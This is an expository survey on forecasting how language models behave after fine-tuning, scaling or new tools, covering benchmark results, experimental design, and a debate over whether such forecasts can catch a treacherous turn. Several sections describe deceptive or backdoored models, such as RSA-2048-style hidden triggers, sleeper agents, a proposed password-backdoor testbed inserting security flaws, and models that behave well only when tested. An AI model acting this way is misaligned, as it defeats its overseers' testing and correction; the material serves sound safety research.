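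One method runs the model on the training examples before fine-tuning and averages its activations from the end of each example. It then adds a multiple of this average to the model's activations while the model answers the test questions, and uses those answers as the forecast. With Qwen3-14B, the calculation took about 450 seconds for each of two datasets, while fine-tuning took about 1,700 and 2,500 seconds.

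The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target when asked for its favourite animal, leader or place. The last column comes from fine-tuning on ordinary data.

| Target of the biased data | Before training | Forecast | After biased data | After ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% | 13.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 9.4% |
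| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% | 0.8% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third has the right direction but is far too low, and the fourth has the wrong direction. The average error is 40.5 percentage points, compared with 46 for a forecaster who expects no change. Fine-tuning on any of this data nearly eliminated the preference for New York, so copying the results for ordinary data would have reduced the average error to 28.5 points (the researchers treated small changes as no change, so this figure is approximate). Copying would have required a training run, but one run on ordinary data could serve as a baseline for many biased datasets.

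The researchers also did not fix their forecasts in advance. The method requires choosing how strongly to add the average, and they tried a range of strengths and reported the best result. For Reagan, no strength they tried gave a result close to 98%, and setting it too high made the model produce repetitive nonsense.

The results for safety are similar. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses to 40.75% of attacks before fine-tuning. This rose to 45.40% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 47.85% after fine-tuning on secure code, so a forecast that only the insecure code would cause emergent misalignment would have been wrong. The method predicted 44.85% for insecure code and 45.05% for secure code. Its average error across these two datasets and two sets of ordinary instructions was 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for a forecast of no change.

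The activations gave the right direction for three of the four biases, while a keyword search and a reading of the data by GPT-4o both detected none. This suggests that the activations contain some information that isn't visible in the text, but not enough to forecast accurately how large each bias will be.

### Looking for patterns in the data

Another approach is to look for accidental patterns in the training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers assemble this data in chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, and that models also learn incidental features of each chunk. If the coding examples use unusually formal language, a model may learn to respond to formal language with code. In one example from the paper, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13 and replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13.

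They built one tool that searches for such failures and another that traces them back to the data. The first combines features of prompts, such as the subject or the required format, and keeps trying the combinations that produce the worst responses. When the researchers reworded the prompts 20 ways, the average failure rate fell only slightly, so the failures were not tied to exact wordings.

The second tool needs the training data, so the researchers used it on Tülu 3, an open model whose developers have released that data. Many of the failures had simple causes, such as an unnoticed correlation or a broad idea represented by only a few narrow examples. The researchers also altered the data to test whether these patterns caused the failures.

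This work explains failures after they happen. A large dataset contains a huge number of accidental correlations, most of them probably harmless, so it is much easier to find one that could explain a known failure than to predict which ones will cause failures. To make a forecast, someone would have to list the suspicious correlations before training and predict the effect of each.

Suppose the customer-service data for the coding assistant contain 2,000 questions that end with "Is that right?", and in 95% of them the customer is mistaken and the reply says so. A forecaster who suspects that the assistant will learn to disagree whenever it sees the phrase, rather than when the customer is mistaken, would predict that it will start rejecting true statements about Python that end the same way but still accept them without that ending. Someone who compares topics would expect no change in either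 case, because none of the data are about Python.

The administrator could then train a second copy on the same number of conversations, with the customer right in half of the questions that end this way. If the phrase is the cause, the second copy should accept the true statements. A forecaster who predicts both results has identified the feature of the data that matters. The test needs only two training runs, though repeating each with a few seeds would make it more reliable.

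## Should one axis be shifted, or several at once?

Shifting one axis makes it easier to tell why a forecast failed. Shifting several at once is closer to what happens when a developer releases a new model, and it leaves fewer similar cases whose results a forecaster could copy. An administrator can get much of both benefits by showing the forecaster what each change does alone and asking what the changes will do together.

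The next version of the coding assistant, for instance, might have more parameters, new tools and new fine-tuning data. Someone who can forecast the effect of new tools on the old model hasn't shown that they can forecast how the new version will behave. But if the administrator changes all three and the forecast is wrong, the forecaster may have misjudged any of the changes, or how they combine.

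### Finding the cause of a failed forecast

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described a general version of this problem in the early twentieth century. A hypothesis predicts an observation only when combined with other assumptions, such as how the measuring instruments work. A failed prediction therefore shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes Duhem's discussion of an experiment by Foucault. The theory that light consists of particles implied that light would travel faster in water than in air, but the experiment showed the opposite. Duhem argued that light might still consist of particles, because the prediction also relied on assumptions about how water acts on the particles.

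Blaming another assumption is sometimes the right response. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was disturbing Uranus. Their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers tried the same approach with Mercury and proposed a planet called Vulcan, but this failed, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

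Shifting a single axis leaves fewer possible explanations for a failed forecast, but it doesn't remove Duhem's problem, because the forecast still depends on the grader, the harness and the choice of tasks. A developer can always blame the harness, but the philosopher Larry Laudan objects to treating every logically possible defence of a hypothesis as reasonable. The cases of Neptune and Vulcan suggest that a developer who blames the harness should forecast what the score will be once it is repaired.

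### When two changes don't simply add up

Suppose the assistant solves 80% of a set of tasks. A larger model with the old tools solves 90%, and the old model with new tools solves 60%. The administrator asks how well the larger model will do with the new tools.

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% (odds of 4) | 60% (odds of 1.5) |
| Larger model | 90% (odds of 9) | ? |

A simple forecast adds the two effects in log-odds, which is the same as multiplying the odds. The larger model multiplies the odds of success by 9/4 = 2.25, and the new tools multiply them by 1.5/4 = 0.375. Together they give odds of 4 × 2.25 × 0.375 = 3.375, or a success rate of 77%.

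If the result is far from 77%, the two changes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. A result of 95% could mean that the old model failed because it called the new tools incorrectly, while the larger model calls them correctly and benefits from them. A result of 50% could mean that the new tools are unreliable and the larger model uses them more often. A forecaster who predicted either result from such a hypothesis would have done more than extrapolate from the single changes.

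The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to combine the effects of the shifts. Adding percentage points gives a forecast of 70%, and multiplying the failure rates gives 80%. A result of 72% would therefore be weak evidence of an interaction, while 50% or 95% would be stronger evidence because neither is close to any of the forecasts. The administrator should choose the formula before seeing the result.

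Sampling error also makes the forecast uncertain. With 100 tasks for each of the three known results, the 95% confidence interval for the 77% forecast is about 58% to 89%. With 400 tasks for each, it is 68% to 84%. Using the same tasks in every condition usually narrows the interval further.

Testing each change separately also helps to explain a failed forecast. Suppose a forecaster expected 90% from the larger model, 80% from the old model with the new tools, and 90% from both changes together, but the combined result was 50%. The table shows the results that each change would produce on its own under three explanations.

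| What the forecaster misjudged | Larger model, old tools | Old model, new tools | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new tools | 90% | 31% | 50% |
| The larger model | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Only the combination | 90% | 80% | 50% |

An administrator who tested only the combined shift couldn't tell which of these explanations was correct. Even with results for each shift alone and for both together, a fault in the harness that affected only the larger model with the new tools would look like an interaction between the two shifts.

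### One change at a time, or every combination?

In *The arrangement of field experiments*, the statistician Ronald Fisher (1926) preferred factorial designs for agricultural trials, which test every combination of the changes. He rejected the common advice to study one question at a time.

Factorial designs are efficient because every run helps estimate every effect. With three changes and eight runs, a factorial design compares four runs that include a given change with four that don't. Testing one change at a time splits the eight runs between the original condition and the three changes, so each comparison is two against two. Matching the factorial design's precision this way would take 16 runs, which still couldn't show whether the changes interact.

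A test at the bearing manufacturer SKF shows how large an interaction can be. On a relative scale, standard bearings lasted 18 units. A new heat treatment alone raised this to 21, and a change to the shape of the outer ring alone raised it to 23. Adding the two gains gives a forecast of 26 for bearings with both changes, but they lasted 106.

The number of combinations doubles with each axis, so testing every combination of five axes takes 32 conditions. This is less work with AI models than the number suggests, because changing the wording, tools or task combination doesn't require training. Four models are enough (small and large, each with and without the new fine-tuning data), and the administrator can test each one under eight conditions. But with only one training run for each model, the random seed could account for some of the apparent effects of scale and data.

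A fractional factorial design saves further runs by testing only some of the combinations. With five axes, a well-chosen half of the 32 is enough to estimate all five single effects and all ten pairwise interactions, provided that interactions between three or more axes are negligible. With smaller fractions, the effect of one axis can be indistinguishable from an interaction between others. Suppose an administrator tests the larger model, the new tools and the new wording separately, then all three together. If the larger model seems to help, the cause could instead be that the new tools and the new wording work well together, because these four runs can't separate the two explanations.

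A prediction evaluation could give forecasters the results for the original condition and each single change, then ask them to predict the results for some of the combinations. The log-odds sum would be the baseline. Ge and colleagues used the same sum for coding agents, and it forecast unseen pairs of familiar models and harnesses very well. A forecaster can beat this baseline consistently only by predicting interactions.

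### Is it possible to change only one thing?

One way to isolate an axis is to divide existing data differently. *ControlledShifts* (2026) does this for trajectory prediction, the task of forecasting how things will move. One function describes each scenario by some feature, and another uses that description to choose which scenarios to withhold from training. Because all the scenarios come from the same collection, their format and quality stay the same. Replacing the first function makes it possible to test a different feature on the same data.

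Splitting by one feature also changes other features that tend to go with it. If an administrator withholds the longest programs from the coding assistant's initial evaluations, the test programs will probably contain more unusual faults. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language processing, makes a similar point about text classification, where a change of subject often changes how common each correct answer is. The review puts all studies of multiple shifts in one category, so its classification can't show which combinations are hardest.

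Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, compared combinations directly. They tested 26 methods of image classification on 168 pairs of training and test sets, which took more than 100,000 models. In one of their datasets, the classifier has to say whether a picture shows a square, an ellipse or a heart. The researchers created three kinds of shift by changing the training pictures:

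- Spurious correlation: nearly all squares are red, ellipses yellow and hearts blue, but in the test any shape can have any colour.
- Low data drift: red shapes are rare in training but common in the test.
- Unseen data: blue shapes never appear in training.

They combined shifts by applying them to different features, such as the colour of the shape and the colour of the background. Accuracy generally fell as the number of shifts rose. But spurious correlation alone lowered accuracy more than the other two shifts together, and adding either of them to it lowered accuracy hardly any further. This is probably because a classifier that has learned to rely on colour already ignores the shape, so an unfamiliar background can't make it much less accurate.

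The log-odds sum would be too pessimistic when one change dominates. Suppose new wording alone lowers the coding assistant's score from 80% to 70%, and new tools alone lower it to 60%. The sum gives a forecast of 47% for both changes together, but if the tools dominate, the score will stay near 60%. An administrator could therefore add a second baseline that uses the score under the worst single change as its forecast.

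These results come from image classifiers, and the comparison of different numbers of shifts relied mainly on two datasets, because the others had too few images to keep the training sets the same size. The study also shows that it is easy to shift another axis by accident. With LLaVA-1.5, a general model that answers questions about images, changing the prompt raised accuracy on the shapes from 49% to 86%.

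### Forecasting new models and new data together

AlignmentForecastBench, the benchmark in *Alignment Forecasting*, shifts two of this reference's axes at once. It has over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given failure mode, such as sycophancy or deception. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Ten datasets each teach one failure mode in one field, such as sycophantic business advice. Six contain harmless questions and answers, and 16 are samples of real training data, ten of them with bad examples mixed in.

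The researchers measure each failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions that have one misaligned answer. The correct forecast is "yes" if the model chooses misaligned answers significantly more often after fine-tuning and the increase is larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

Forecasters could learn from 12 weaker models and 20 datasets. The test used the five strongest models and nine other datasets, so every test question involved both a new model and new data. The answer was "yes" for 22% of the 426 test questions.

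The researchers also divided up the variation in outcomes for the 12 weaker models. The failure mode accounted for 8% of it, the dataset for 33% and the model for 19%. The remaining 40% is a mixture of noise and interactions between model and dataset, which the analysis can't separate. Knowing the average effect of each model and dataset on each failure mode would therefore explain at most 60% of the variation. Repeating the training runs with new seeds would help show how much of the rest is predictable.

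The table shows how well different forecasters ranked the test questions.

| Forecaster | What it had to go on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model under test | 100 training examples and its own failure rates before fine-tuning | 0.448 |
| 17 frontier models | The same information about the model under test | 0.48–0.65 |
| Inkling, an open model | The same, after fine-tuning on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
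| Base rates | How often each failure mode had increased before | 0.713 |
| Three frontier models | As above, plus results from weaker models trained on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| Decomposed forecaster | Base rates, a reading of the dataset and the model's earlier failure rate | 0.801 |

Frontier models did badly with only a prompt. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.653, less than a simple table of base rates. In a smaller trial with two of the models, showing them more than 100 training examples didn't help.

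Seeing results from weaker models raised three frontier models' forecasting scores from between 0.57 and 0.64 to between 0.72 and 0.76, with most of the gain coming from the first weaker model. With these results, only the model is still new to the forecaster, so the gain could mean that the new dataset had caused much of the difficulty. But some of the gain may have come from base rates, because the results also show which failure modes commonly increase, and forecasts from those base rates alone score almost as well.

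The decomposed forecaster works in several steps:

1. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the report and some examples, then rates from 0 to 100 how coherently the data push a model towards each failure mode. The researchers average five ratings.
3. The highest rating for any failure mode becomes a measure of how broadly the dataset might corrupt a model.
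4. A logistic regression combines the rating for the failure mode in question (γ), the highest rating (B), the failure mode's base rate (α) and the model's failure rate before fine-tuning (b).

With each quantity in standard deviations from its training average, the fitted formula is

log-odds = −1.97 + 0.96α + 2.40B − 0.50γ − 0.19b.

When everything is average, the forecast is 12%. If B and γ are both one standard deviation higher, it rises to 48%. B and γ are almost the same measure, with a correlation of 0.97, and removing γ leaves the forecasts about as good, so the negative weight on γ doesn't mean that coherent bad data are safer.

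The decomposed forecaster's Brier score was 0.134. Always forecasting the 25% rate from the training questions would have scored 0.174. Given the same four quantities, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the questions nearly as well (AUROC 0.785), but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the constant forecast.

### What the 0.801 measures

The overall AUROC mixes several kinds of comparison. If sycophancy often increased in earlier training runs and sabotage rarely did, a forecaster can score well by always giving sycophancy the higher probability. That is why base rates score 0.713 overall. Within a single failure mode they score exactly 0.500, because the forecast is the same for every dataset, so a developer can't use them to tell which dataset is safer.

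Reading the data does help with that choice. Within a failure mode, the full forecaster's average AUROC was 0.792, compared with 0.700 for a version that used only the base rate and the model's earlier failure rate.

The forecaster uses much less information about models than about datasets. Three of its four quantities are the same for every model, and the evidence for the fourth is weak once the analysis accounts for the correlation between results from the same dataset. *Alignment Forecasting* acknowledges that the forecaster mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is. The forecaster succeeded on questions where both the model and the data were new, but this is little evidence that it can predict how two models' responses to the same data will differ.

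An administrator who shifts several axes should therefore also score forecasts on each axis separately. Here that would mean holding the dataset and failure mode constant and asking which models will get worse. In those comparisons, only the models' earlier failure rates could distinguish them.

### When a comparison changes two things

Another of the study's comparisons shows how Duhem's problem arises in practice. The researchers fine-tuned a second copy of Inkling on examples of its own reasoning that had led to good forecasts. It scored 0.542, well below the 0.682 of the copy trained only on outcomes. But the original model was rarely right when the answer was "yes", so selecting its good forecasts cut the share of "yes" cases from about 25% to 12%. The lower score could come from the reasoning or from this imbalance.

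The researchers also used the forecasts to clean a dataset. They started with 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations and removed 244 that seemed likely to cause misbehaviour. On most models this led to less misalignment than deleting 500 conversations at random, but the two methods differed in both how many conversations they removed and which ones. A second control deleted 244 at random. The table gives the average rise in misaligned answers after fine-tuning, in percentage points, for three of the models.

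| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | 244 deleted at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Choosing conversations by forecast was better for two models and worse for GPT-4.1 when the number of conversations was held constant. Most of the improvements over no filtering were tiny.

In long conversations with an AI auditor, the filtered and unfiltered versions of GPT-4.1 behaved about equally badly. The forecaster's training differed from this test in two ways. It had learned to predict multiple-choice answers rather than conduct in conversation, and to judge whole datasets rather than single examples. The original conversations also contained little misalignment to remove. We can't tell from this result which of these explains the lack of a clear benefit.

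### The best forecaster can depend on the axis

The researchers compared the logistic regression with more flexible statistical methods, such as boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Which method did better depended on what was new.

| What was new | Logistic regression | Flexible methods |
|---|---|---|
| The data, with familiar weaker models | 0.92 | up to 0.95 |
| The model, with familiar data | 0.80 | 0.78–0.80 |
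| The data and the model, with stronger models | 0.79 | 0.74–0.77 |

An administrator who tested the forecasters only on new data would have preferred a flexible method, which did worse on stronger models. The researchers think the flexible methods fitted the weaker models too closely. They avoided this mistake by choosing the logistic regression based on its results when they held out one model at a time.

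The three rows of the table use different questions, so they don't establish that new models are harder to forecast than new data. The first row covers only three new datasets. One is harmless and another was designed to teach a failure mode, and those two may have been easy to tell apart. The choice of cases also matters a lot. Across 200 random splits that held out both models and datasets, the decomposed forecaster's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

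A fair comparison would test forecasts for the weaker models on the nine test datasets and for the five stronger models on the familiar datasets. The researchers didn't score forecasts on these mixed cases, so nobody knows how much of the difficulty came from each axis, or whether shifting both at once was harder than the separate effects would suggest. They had already run some of the necessary training, since the weaker-model results that helped the frontier models came from these mixed cases.

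## Does skill at forecasting one shift carry over to another?

Skill at forecasting one shift seems to carry over partly to similar shifts. Nobody has shown that it carries over to the behaviour that matters most for safety, and in some cases nobody can run the test that would show it. Even a well-designed prediction evaluation can therefore provide little evidence about the worst risks.

### Hubinger's objection

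Hubinger (2023), in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, wants developers to demonstrate that they understand their models, and considers prediction as one way to do so. He doubts that it would work, for these reasons:

1. The behaviour that matters most is a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well until it has a good opportunity to turn on its overseers.
2. Whether a model will do this is a question about how its behaviour generalises, so prediction evaluations at least ask the right kind of question.
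3. Nobody can test this case directly, because testers may be unable to create the condition that triggers it.
4. Forecasters therefore have to prove themselves on other shifts, and it's unclear why skill on those would transfer.
5. A forecaster might do well on any testable shift without the relevant understanding, for example by getting good at predicting ordinary web text, or by training a similar model and seeing what it does.

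Restricting the forecaster and including a nearest-neighbour baseline address much of the fifth point, but not the fourth. A forecaster who understands why models fail to reverse facts may still have no idea whether a model is deceiving its developers.

The third point is widely shared. *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes the most fundamental problem as getting AIs to reject catastrophically dangerous options when nobody can safely test whether they will. A forecaster can be right about 9,999 prompts and wrong about the one where the AI takes such an option. Hubinger also wants worst-case guarantees, because a good average over a narrow set of tests has the same weakness as ordinary behavioural testing.

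### The RSA-2048 example

Hubinger uses an example from Paul Christiano to explain why some conditions are untestable. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large unknown primes. Suppose a model behaves badly only when its input contains those primes. Checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication, but finding the right pair is beyond present computing power. Testers could know exactly how the model works and still be unable to write the prompt that triggers the bad behaviour. If someone factors the number, the model will misbehave in use. Scientific American reports that an engineer has factored RSA-260, which has only 260 digits.

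The example is deliberately artificial, though *Sleeper Agents* (2024) shows that when researchers train a language model to misbehave only under a certain condition, the misbehaviour can survive standard safety training. This result isn't evidence that models develop such behaviour on their own.

The example is a stronger argument against testing than against understanding. Someone who found the rule in the model's weights could correctly forecast the misbehaviour, but nobody could score the forecast. Testers could try editing the model so that its check always passes, then see what it does. But the model might carry out the check in a way too complicated for anyone to recognise, and an edit might make even a harmless model misbehave.

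### Turner's reply

Later in 2023, another alignment researcher, Alex Turner, proposed a very strict prediction evaluation. A government would supply a range of prompts, and developers would predict their model's next-token probabilities without running it. They could use other AI systems only if they could predict those systems equally well, so they couldn't train a similar model and copy its answers.

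When Hubinger raised his objection, Turner replied that knowledge of web text would help a forecaster but would not be enough. To predict the probabilities precisely across many prompts, developers would have to model, at least implicitly, the relevant circuits, which are the parts of the network that carry out its computations. They would then learn an important part of what the model does, though not all of it. Turner was quite uncertain about this, but said he would be surprised to find little transfer to the cases that matter.

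Hubinger answered with a thought experiment in which a superintelligent model has a hidden goal and predicts web text almost perfectly only because doing so serves that goal for now. Forecasters can do very well by treating the model as a perfect predictor of web text, without learning anything about the goal. Their forecasts fail as soon as the model detects a chance to act on the goal.

Turner doubted that real models are such pure predictors of web text. He thought exact probabilities would reveal something about a model's internals, but he didn't know how much. He also accepted that different algorithms can produce nearly the same probabilities. The bracket models described earlier, for example, all labelled familiar strings almost perfectly but followed different rules on unfamiliar ones.

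Turner conceded the practical point. He had first offered the test as sufficient grounds for releasing a model, but later saw it as one evaluation among several. In 2024 he stopped endorsing the proposal for a different reason. He no longer believed in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might pretend to share its developers' aims.

Others pointed out that developers could make a model easier to forecast without understanding it any better. They could train it to rely more on simple statistics about which words follow which, or to perform poorly unless the prompt contains a secret string.

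Turner also suggested asking developers to predict what a model will do after someone edits its activations, for example by switching off an attention head. This seems a better test of his claim, because statistics about web text wouldn't be enough to predict the result. The test would still miss a hidden goal if none of the edits affected the parts of the network that represent it.

### What evidence would favour either side

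An administrator could plant a behaviour in several models that appears only under a rare condition, then recruit teams of forecasters. Half the teams, chosen at random, would practise forecasting how those models respond to ordinary shifts, such as new wording or new tools, and get feedback on their scores. The other half would practise on unrelated models. All the teams would then forecast what the models with the planted behaviour will do under the rare condition.

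If practice on ordinary shifts improved forecasts of the planted behaviour, that would support Turner's view. Hubinger's view would gain support if practice improved only forecasts of ordinary shifts, or if teams that knew only the statistics of the training text forecast those shifts as well as teams that had studied the models' internals.

Comparing each team's scores on the two kinds of test would be less informative without randomly assigned practice. Careful teams probably do better on both kinds, so the scores could be correlated even if nothing the teams learned about the models transferred. With 20 teams, a correlation would also have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant.

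The theorem about agents that do well under many shifts doesn't settle the dispute either, because it requires success under far more shifts than any such experiment could include.

### Trained forecasters on unfamiliar data

There is some direct evidence about transfer from AI forecasters. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained forecasters for OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A forecaster reads one question with the model's reasoning and answer, and makes one of two forecasts:

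- Repetition: how likely the model is to give the same answer if asked again.
- Removal: how much deleting each part of the question would reduce the chance of that answer.

Each forecaster starts as a copy of OLMo and learns from the results of running OLMo ten times on each version of a question. The researchers scored the forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for random guesses.

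In the mildest test, the forecasters trained on factual claims from the FEVEROUS dataset, but not on its numerical claims, and then made forecasts for the numerical claims. They scored 0.57 on removal and 0.31 on repetition. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same reasoning but had no training on OLMo's behaviour. GPT-5.4 scored 0.32 on removal and 0.22 on repetition, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.46 and 0.17.

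The researchers then held out each of three whole datasets in turn and trained on the other two. The table gives the scores on the held-out dataset before and after brief further training on it.

| Held-out dataset | Removal, before | Removal, after | Repetition, before | Repetition, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS (factual claims) | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| RuleTaker (logic puzzles) | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
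| TreeCut (mathematics problems) | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The scores before further training are the better measure of transfer, because afterwards the forecaster has seen results from the new dataset. Skill at forecasting removal transferred fairly well, but skill at forecasting repetition hardly transferred to mathematics and didn't transfer to logic puzzles at all. An administrator who tested only removal would have overestimated how well forecasting skill transfers in general.

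Skill also carried over from one kind of forecast to another. The researchers took a forecaster trained on removal and trained it further to predict whether OLMo's answer depended on a hint from the user. It scored 0.80, compared with 0.73 for a forecaster trained only on hints and 0.77 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the two trained forecasters were nearly equal (0.817 and 0.814) on a correlation that uses the forecasts' values and not just their order.

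It's unclear whether the forecasters learned anything about how OLMo works. One that started from random weights scored 0.53 on removal, compared with 0.72 for one that started as a copy of OLMo, but the first started with no knowledge of language. Leaving out OLMo's reasoning lowered the score on removal only from 0.72 to 0.71, so the question and answer contained nearly all the useful information. The reasoning mattered much more on repetition.

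All these tests used ordinary questions, and Levy and colleagues say they haven't established how well the forecasters would do on very different tasks. The results suggest Turner is right to expect some transfer, but they don't address Hubinger's objection, which is about models that behave differently when they get an opportunity.

### Realistic settings, simple settings and testbeds

Chan says an administrator could base the test on a specific dangerous use, such as cyberattacks, or on a simple, artificial setting, as in the reversal-curse tests on invented celebrities. The artificial setting takes fewer resources and is easier to interpret, but understanding of one use may not transfer to another. If transfer is poor, the administrator has to test the dangerous use itself.

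Some safety researchers propose a compromise called a testbed, which is a problem that resembles the real one but is much easier to grade. Aerospace engineers similarly test rocket parts in wind tunnels and pressure chambers because launching a rocket is an expensive way to find a fault. In AI, developers may want a model to stay honest on questions too hard for any human to check. They can test their methods on a shift from questions a schoolchild could check to questions only an expert could check.

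A testbed should share the feature that makes the real problem hard and vary in everything else. If all the questions in this example were about chemistry, a forecaster might learn something about chemistry questions that doesn't apply to honesty in general, so the administrator should use several subjects and several models.

A treacherous turn is hard to forecast because it depends on a condition that the forecaster can't create. An administrator can reproduce this difficulty with a secret password. Suppose the administrator makes ten copies of the coding assistant and tosses a coin for each. On heads, the administrator trains the copy to insert a security flaw whenever a request contains the password, which is long and random. On tails, the administrator trains it to respond to the password with something harmless, such as adding a comment to the code. Forecasters can study all ten copies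 but don't know the password, and they predict how each copy will respond to it. The administrator then enters the password and scores the forecasts. Someone guessing at random would get nine or more right about 1% of the time.

The administrator should also vary the type of trigger, the bad behaviour, the base model and the training method. Otherwise, forecasters could succeed by learning how this administrator plants behaviours. Something similar happened on one benchmark for detecting planted behaviour, where several methods did well by searching for simple triggers because most of the benchmark's triggers happened to be simple.

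Even in a varied testbed, training a flaw into a model deliberately may leave traces that a naturally developed flaw wouldn't, so a team that finds every planted flaw could still miss one that developed naturally.

### Making the shift smaller

A developer can also avoid much of the transfer problem by making the test more like real use. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which produced the GPT-5.4 forecasts described earlier, does this by having a new model continue real conversations. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They excluded conversations that came from business customers or had attached files, so the forecasts apply best to the other conversations.

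In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right. Three of their six misses were about extremist content, where the prompts never produced an unsafe reply and so couldn't show a change. Most of the 13 cases came from earlier releases that the researchers analysed in retrospect.

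Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, and these differences persist from model to model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for copying the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

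The simulation shows little about why GPT-5.4 misbehaves, because the team measured the new model's behaviour instead of deducing it from a hypothesis about its causes. A pollster can likewise forecast an election without knowing why people vote as they do. The largest errors also came mainly from differences between the simulated and the real software. Williams and colleagues estimate that with perfectly faithful software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Better engineering would therefore improve the forecasts more than a better theory of the model would.

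Accuracy also depends on the size of the shift. When the researchers replaced recent traffic with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Tools add another difference, because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, so a second language model has to simulate the tools' responses. In a trial on OpenAI's internal coding work, a judge model was shown a real run and a simulated one. It picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulator had access to the code, the original conversation and records of past tool use, and 11.6% of the time when it had none of these.

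Realistic traffic helps with one of Hubinger's concerns, that a model may recognise a test and behave well only during the test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from an evaluation, it answered yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those in each group of traditional evaluations.

Simulation helps much less with a model that acts only when a rare opportunity arises. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would take about 30 million. Sampling more of the risky conversations could reduce that number, but only if the trigger appears in old conversations. A new tool may create opportunities that no earlier user could have given the model.

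An administrator can still use the simulation to test a developer's understanding by asking for forecasts of the results before it runs. The developer would have to say which kinds of misbehaviour will become more or less common, and why. Copying the previous model's rates would not be enough, because that means forecasting no change, which would have missed all 11 large changes for GPT-5.4.
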